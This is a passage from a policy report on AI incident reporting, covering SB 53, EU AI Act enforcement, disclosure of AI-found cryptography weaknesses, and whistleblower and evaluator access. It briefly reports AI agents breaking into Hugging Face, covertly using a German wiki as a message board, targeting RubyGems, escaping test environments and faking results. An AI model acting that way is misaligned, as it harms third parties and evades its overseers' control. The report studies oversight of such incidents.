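Another objection is cost. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, is quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) as saying that OpenAI's proposals would mean more spending on staff and monitoring, which large companies can absorb more easily than new ones. This could create a "moat" around the established developers. Kimura still thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument about cost against state rules a year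 earlier, and it now says that its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

His objection applies mainly to monitoring and security, since a report costs little. Most start-ups are also exempt because they do not train models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reduce the burden further, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a simple notice during an emergency, send the details afterward, and report less serious matters at regular intervals.

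Companies also worry that reports will expose trade secrets or reveal weaknesses to attackers. SB 53 addresses this by limiting access to reports and exempting them from public records law, though these protections may be too strict. Arnold and Llerena agree that developers need assurances of confidentiality, but they would let states share more with federal agencies and close allies, and let officials warn companies at risk. They also value public discussion, because many of the people best able to interpret the Hugging Face breach worked outside government.

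The most serious objection is that a duty to report could discourage developers from looking for problems. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company can reduce what it has to send by doing fewer assessments. The law also requires them to publish and follow a framework for assessing these risks, but it sets no minimum standard for the assessments. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for testing, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

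The same difficulty affects incident reports, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it chose to search its old test runs. A developer that had not searched would have had nothing to report, even under a much wider definition of an incident.

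## The European Union's reporting duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Its rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and European officials can learn more from them than Californian officials can from SB 53. Most leading developers have agreed to describe each new model and its risks to officials when they release it, and to report incidents. The documents go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which is the EU's executive. For the first year, the office had to rely on companies' cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and fine companies that refuse.

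### What Article 55 requires

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, so the Commission can receive the first notice before training ends.

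Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5* reproduces, then sets four continuing duties. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Incident reports go to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

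- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlike part of California's definition, the EU's has no billion-dollar threshold. But the word "serious" is open to interpretation, and the list does not mention cyberattacks that steal data without causing any of the listed harms. The voluntary Code of Practice fills that gap for the companies that sign it.

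### The model report

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, commits developers to giving the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on the EU market. The report contains:

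- a description of the model, its abilities and tendencies, and how the developer expects people to use it;
- the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold;
- the results of its risk assessment, with random samples of what the model produced in each relevant test;
- an account of its safeguards and security measures;
- any reports by outside evaluators.

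The samples give officials a limited way to check how the developer interprets its own tests. The developer must also update the report when it has reason to think its judgement no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

There are two exceptions. A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version explaining its decision to go ahead and the office believes it is acting in good faith. It can also leave out whatever national security law requires it to. This could affect American models reviewed under Executive Order 14409, because that review uses a classified benchmark, and OpenAI or Anthropic might be unable to tell the office how a model scored.

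The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. If officials disagree with the developer's judgement, they have to use their enforcement powers, probably after the model is on sale.

### The deadlines for incidents

The Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
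| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof. Developers have longer to report deaths than infrastructure failures, presumably because officials may still be able to stop a failure from spreading.

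After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, the reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role, who was harmed, the root cause and the developer's response. California requires much less. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Under its guidance, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice.

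Under the Code, OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face breach was due by 25 July, five days after the company found evidence of its role and ten days before any deadline under SB 53. The root cause analysis should then have covered the warning signs from May and June.

### Developers that did not sign

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed the Code when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

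A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still obey Article 55. It can show that it complies by other suitable means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. The Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days. The company could also argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is not a serious incident, because the category for cybersecurity breaches comes from the Code.

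### What the AI Office can demand

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of the office that are designed to be used in sequence. Under Article 91, the office can require documents and information. Under Article 92, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

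Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incomplete information, which matters when the office has few other sources. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how developers must provide access to a model and how they can respond before the Commission fines them (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

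The office has few people for this work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the office to a risk by simple majority vote. An alert allows the office to request information, test the model and ask for changes (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

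### How the office has used its powers

Before August, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models. In May, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, and that talks with Anthropic were "good exchanges" but had not reached that stage (Reuters). Pisonero Hernández reported that by June Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that from August companies would have to grant access where necessary.

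The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

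Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which relayed the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent them requests. Virkkunen did not name either company in her speeches, but she said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The "investigation" may therefore consist partly of questions that the two companies' competitors also received.

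The Commission has not announced a fine, a recall or a compulsory test of any model. It has also not announced a request specifically about Mythos or Fable, but a full answer about Anthropic's intrusions would have to cover Mythos 5, which was one of the models behind them. In September, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

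### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Both could be true, because OpenAI may have filed the report after publishing its statement on 21 July. The date of the report is not public.

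It is less clear whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board. Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on it but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cited Reuters. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks by Regnier, in which he said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident he meant.

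The agents wrote about 18,000 posts on the wiki, but nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable harm. OpenAI treated the incident as misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways nobody intended, rather than as a security breach (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting such a case. Such behaviour may still be an early sign of something worse, as OpenAI's message boards were before the attack on Hugging Face.

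In a third case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes this as a failure to submit a required report. The Commission confirmed only that no report was filed, and whether the Act required one depends on how serious the incident was. Euractiv thought OpenAI might be reading the duty fairly narrowly.

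### Models used only inside a company

According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never went on sale. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exclusion puts the testing incidents outside the Act.

The Commission disagrees, at least in part, and told Soares that a developer's duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one such run as the same model. On that view, the Act could cover an unreleased version of a model already on sale. It is much harder to apply the Act to a new model that the developer trains from scratch and never sells. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told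 Soares there was no clear consensus, because legislators built the Act around products on the market.

The Commission has an easier argument in the Hugging Face case because the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on general release two days before the break-in began. If that release included the EU, OpenAI could not rely on the research exemption for Sol. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

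The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission might argue that it stops applying to a test once agents reach the internet. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face.

The Act's preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product sold to others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only inside a US company is therefore probably outside the Act, although the company might find that hard to argue if the model helps run a service it sells in Europe. Selling a model only to Americans would also normally keep it off the EU market. Mythos 5.1 was probably not exempt, even though Anthropic first offered it only to American organisations, because Anthropic sold the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.1.

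### Who else may see the reports

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under the Act. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Commission can still exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality agreement with it. They hope the United States will benefit, since the AI Office may soon know things about American models that American officials do not.

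However, the Act allows this exchange only with "regulatory authorities". CAISI and UK AISI test models but do not regulate them, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. An agreement with the US or UK government might therefore not be enough to get a report to the people best able to use it.

Finance supervisors in the EU have no clear right to the reports either. Each country can assign a separate authority to check high-risk AI systems in financial institutions (European Parliamentary Research Service (2026)). That authority checks the AI a bank uses, for example to decide who gets a loan, not whether a frontier model could break into the bank. National authorities must tell the European Central Bank about anything they find that could matter for banking supervision, but the Act does not require the AI Office to do the same.

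Article 78 leaves existing arrangements for exchanging information and issuing warnings in place, so the AI Office could probably warn the ECB or a member state's national security agency about a dangerous model. But neither body could insist on reading the developer's report.

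## Anthropic's cryptography findings of 2026 and the expert review panel

Anthropic's models also found weaknesses in encryption in 2026. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act treats such a finding as an incident, because new mathematics causes no harm until someone uses it. The danger comes from the model's result rather than the model itself, and nobody can withdraw a method of breaking codes once other people have read it.

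Telling everyone at once could therefore do harm, but telling nobody would leave banks and governments relying on a weak system. Security researchers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can repair the flaw, agrees a date with them and publishes afterwards. Anthropic did this with the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. Coordinated disclosure is harder for encryption because, while one maintainer can repair a program, every organisation that uses an encryption method has to replace it if the mathematics behind it is weak.

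### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed method of making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. It was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review by NIST, the US standards agency.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack on the HAWK scheme in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical grid underlying HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, a 67-million-fold reduction. For the next size up, it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too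 much for any attacker. Doubling the key length could restore the lost security, but Anthropic said in a post quoted by CyberScoop that this would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the release with them, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July and posted a notice on NIST's forum the same day. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later. They could act that quickly because they had had weeks to check the mathematics.

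This was an easy case for coordinated disclosure. Anthropic knew whom to tell, and a few weeks of secrecy put no one at risk because nobody was yet using HAWK to protect anything.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal research version of Claude had found. The results concern lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some questions about lattices, such as which grid point lies closest to a given spot, seem very hard even for a quantum computer, and cryptographers build encryption on that difficulty. NIST's standards ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures, both rely on this difficulty. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that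 reaches Cloudflare's network, usually in combination with an older method.

Both standards use structured lattices, in which the grid follows an algebraic pattern. The pattern makes the encryption more efficient but gives an attacker something to exploit. One of the four papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to exploit it. The other three support the security of lattice encryption, especially the less efficient kind without the pattern. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on either kind using conventional computers.

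A structured lattice consists of *k* blocks, each of size *n*. For a fixed number of blocks, the work required by the new attack grows as *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n*. That is much slower than the exponential growth designers had hoped for, so bigger blocks add less security than they thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. At that size, the new attack takes far more work than the old ones, and even against the weakest versions of the two standards it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

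### The panel

These cost estimates come from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Its members, who all serve in a personal capacity, include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research. CIRG says it reviews advances in code-breaking and advises on how to disclose a break.

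Who convened the panel is not publicly known. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer who had co-written the HAWK attack, drew attention to the panel's website on the weekend before the papers came out, then wrote that the panel was "not an Anthropic group" (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The website did not explain how the panel chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority.

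Anthropic had shown the results to several panel members on 16 November. The next day, cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT. According to a Chinese newspaper report carried by Xinhua, the participants largely matched the panel's membership. The report also repeated a commentator's claim that the meeting's online programme had listed a session on Anthropic's results before someone changed the session's title to "Discussion". The panel may have grown out of that meeting, but the evidence for this is weak.

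CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers. The panel concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and left open whether the improvements would ever make it practical. It advised organisations to:

- continue moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more cheaply;
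- choose the highest security level that each application can support;
- combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace any one method quickly.

The panel also urged NIST to standardise more kinds of encryption, even if they are less efficient.

Some members had a stake in the answer. In 2012, Lyubashevsky and another member, Chris Peikert, co-wrote a paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for one kind of structured-lattice encryption. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued in June, five months before Anthropic's papers, that the guarantee rests on an assumption no expert would now advocate relying on. A competent panel would be hard to assemble without people like these, since few others know the subject as well. The panel's advice also goes against their interest, because a wider choice of standards would reduce the world's dependence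 on structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, agreed a day later that the results do not break lattice-based encryption.

### Rumours and early notice

According to Xinhua, Anthropic also told the US government about the lattice results before publication, but neither the date nor the agencies it told are public. So it is unclear whether NIST, whose standards the results could affect, had as much time to review them as the panel did.

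The secret partly leaked. On 27 November, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that AI labs would soon release a major theoretical result that posed no imminent threat. Others spread a more frightening rumour that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method used across the internet. On the morning of 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" that claim (Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The agency evidently did not know what Anthropic was about to publish, and it spent time on a rumour that a short private message could have put in context.

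Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the published findings by repeating its standing advice to move to post-quantum encryption. There is no public sign that Anthropic had told the agency about the findings in advance.

In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained "confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to speed up their move to those standards, starting with their most critical systems, and said it planned to bring forward the dates for retiring older standards.

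### The discoveries that remain unpublished

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call.

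In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They added that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

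*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* account that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of it since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. "Replicated" suggests that OpenAI knew there was something to find, whereas the companies used the word "separately". Both words could be accurate if OpenAI had heard a rumour but worked out the method itself.

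Reuters reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October. If the NSA made the request because of this weakness, it knew about it at least a month before warning the public.

The table sets out who is known to have had early notice of each set of findings.

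| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in encryption now in use |
|---|---|---|
| US security agencies | Anthropic told the government before publication; agencies and date not public | Both companies reported them; the NSA apparently knew by October |
| NIST | Had assessed them by 3 December | Cited the NSA's warning but did not discuss the discoveries |
| Britain's cyber agency | No public sign of early notice | Confirmed by 3 December that a discovery existed |
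| CIRG | Several members saw them on 16 November | No public sign of a briefing |
| Cloudflare | No public sign of early notice | Its chief executive said it had received a briefing |
| Everyone else | 30 November, in full | 2 December, without details |

It is not publicly known whether the British agency learned of the discovery from the companies, from the US government, or in some other way. People who were briefed could not share much. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that "we can't give you all the details yet" (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

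### What the NSA wants next

According to Reuters, the NSA has proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result that AI companies find. Staff doing such sensitive work would need US security clearances. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December, the NSA said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

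Giving the government a first look would guarantee that officials hear of such findings. At present, that depends on the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the government is right to decide who sees this work and when. But the NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about this one. Outsiders cannot tell, but the NSA has publicly called for the affected systems to be replaced, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted to keep exploiting them.

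Clearances could also keep out some of the people best able to judge a result. One of Reuters' sources said that non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Soghoian objects more broadly that foreign companies will do the research anyway, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The companies wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

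### What independent review added

Anthropic published its lattice proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. This check establishes that a theorem is true, but not what it means for a bank that uses ML-KEM. To find out, the panel worked out what resources the attack would need against the real standards, using AI models to help optimise it. The panel gave organisations practical advice on the day they first read about the attack, after two weeks of rumours.

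The panel could do this because cryptographers agree to measure an attack by the number of operations it needs, and anyone who doubts the count can redo it from the published papers. Anthropic and the White House had no shared measure when they argued over how severe the Fable 5 bypass was.

This agreement covers attacks that someone has found. A report that a model looked for an attack and failed is much harder to assess. The panel treated Anthropic's lack of success against unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search. The panel therefore asked AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

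The review also needed time, which Anthropic could allow because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run the lattice attack. Two weeks of private study followed by full publication therefore endangered no one. The same approach may not be safe for the weakness in elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list of discouraged methods that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and Soghoian reads his analysis as pointing to an attack that needs no quantum computer. If so, publishing the method now would help attackers while most organisations are still exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

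Officials and companies could release an independent assessment without revealing the method. The panel has published nothing on the unpublished weaknesses, so organisations have had to choose between informed guesses. Prince advised them to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thought RSA might do as a stopgap. A company with limited staff needs to know which is right before it decides what to replace first. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. Valsorda had used the NSA's advisory to publish his guess about the affected curves within hours, so naming them officially would probably have told attackers little they could not work out themselves.

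## Employees, outside evaluators and auditors as sources

Employees of AI companies and outside evaluators often know more about a model's dangers than any official does, but they usually have to promise secrecy. In a June 2024 letter quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that companies had only weak obligations to inform governments about risks, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns.

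### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR during its own study of the breach. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

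OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information by going outside its procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but it has not published what they were. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

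The three gave separate explanations on social media:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
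- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

On 8 October they also published a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, in which they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

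The two sides partly agree, since Korbak also says the complaint was about how he handled communication. A company can reasonably limit what its staff pass to an evaluator, even one it invited. But outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak gave METR something it should not have seen or something OpenAI found embarrassing, because neither side has published the messages or the rule. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR in its reply to Forlini, but that is not a denial of Korbak's account. If Wang's account is right, contact with METR does not explain all three dismissals.

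The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. So far there is no public sign that it has. On 22 October, METR published the results of three weeks of tests on OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* doesn't say when the tests took place, and they may have come before the dismissals. The dismissals are more likely to affect the remaining employees who deal with outside evaluators, because they now have a reason to check with a lawyer before answering questions.

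### Which disclosures the law protects

None of the published accounts mentions that the three went to the government. The table shows whom they could have told with legal protection.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | Whether telling a private evaluator counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem | No |
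| EU Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | The company's own reporting channel or a competent authority; the public in limited circumstances | Not normally, unless the company has appointed the evaluator to run its reporting channel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Employees and independent contractors | Federal regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or a manager or colleague who can investigate | No |

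Under SB 53, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The largest developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report.

Korbak and Balesni probably had the kind of job that SB 53 covers. If either had taken evidence of such a danger to the attorney general, OpenAI could not lawfully have dismissed him for it. But if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, SB 53 does not seem to help him. SB 53 also does not list Cal OES among the recipients of protected reports, even though members of the public can report incidents there. An employee who reported to Cal OES would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law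 covers all employees and reports to any government agency, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, so it may not cover a warning about a model that is dangerous but legal.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models. Reports can be anonymous. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who make such reports from retaliation. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive takes effect through the national laws of member states, so an engineer in San Francisco can use the channel but may not be able to get a European court to protect her job.

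Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. A confidentiality agreement could not remove that protection. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that Congress pass whistleblower protections and rules on incident reporting.

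One argument for leaving private evaluators off these lists is that an official who receives a trade secret usually has a legal duty to protect it, while a private group may be bound only by a contract, or by nothing. But an evaluator may be the only outsider able to understand what an employee has found. Legislators could protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator their company appointed, without allowing them to send trade secrets to any group they choose.

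### How outside evaluators get access

No US law gives a private evaluator the right to examine a model, so evaluators need an invitation from the developer and accept the developer's terms. METR ran its early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and that nobody should describe the pilots as audits.

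METR has since obtained better terms. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide what non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control. METR could therefore publish a conclusion a company disliked, but the company could withhold the evidence readers would need to check it.

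OpenAI had similar power over the Hugging Face investigation. It could redact the report, and it chose the period the investigators examined, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and suggested a law requiring companies to grant it after serious incidents.

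The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called in July for wider access, so that outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Training data might help explain why a model misbehaved, which UK AISI could not establish for Mythos 5.

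Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, because an evaluator with access to several companies' models is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Evaluators' contracts, which companies rarely publish, mainly determine whether they may go to the government on their own. An evaluator who took a confidential finding to CAISI without permission could face a lawsuit and would probably lose access to future models. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection to people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who discovers that a model can help build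 a weapon may have no violation to report. SB 53 does not protect evaluators because they are not the developer's employees.

Secrecy within an evaluator's organisation also limits what it can pass on. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they discuss it by codename. A METR colleague who regularly meets officials may therefore have no information about the model to share with them.

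METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control, receives funding from UK AISI, and belongs to a NIST consortium and a California cybersecurity task force. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents across the industry. Officials can learn about methods and general patterns through these contacts, but they cannot assume that METR will volunteer a company's secrets.

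METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. It therefore depends less on developers than a paid contractor would, but a developer that dislikes its findings can still decline to invite it back.

### The White House accord and its auditors

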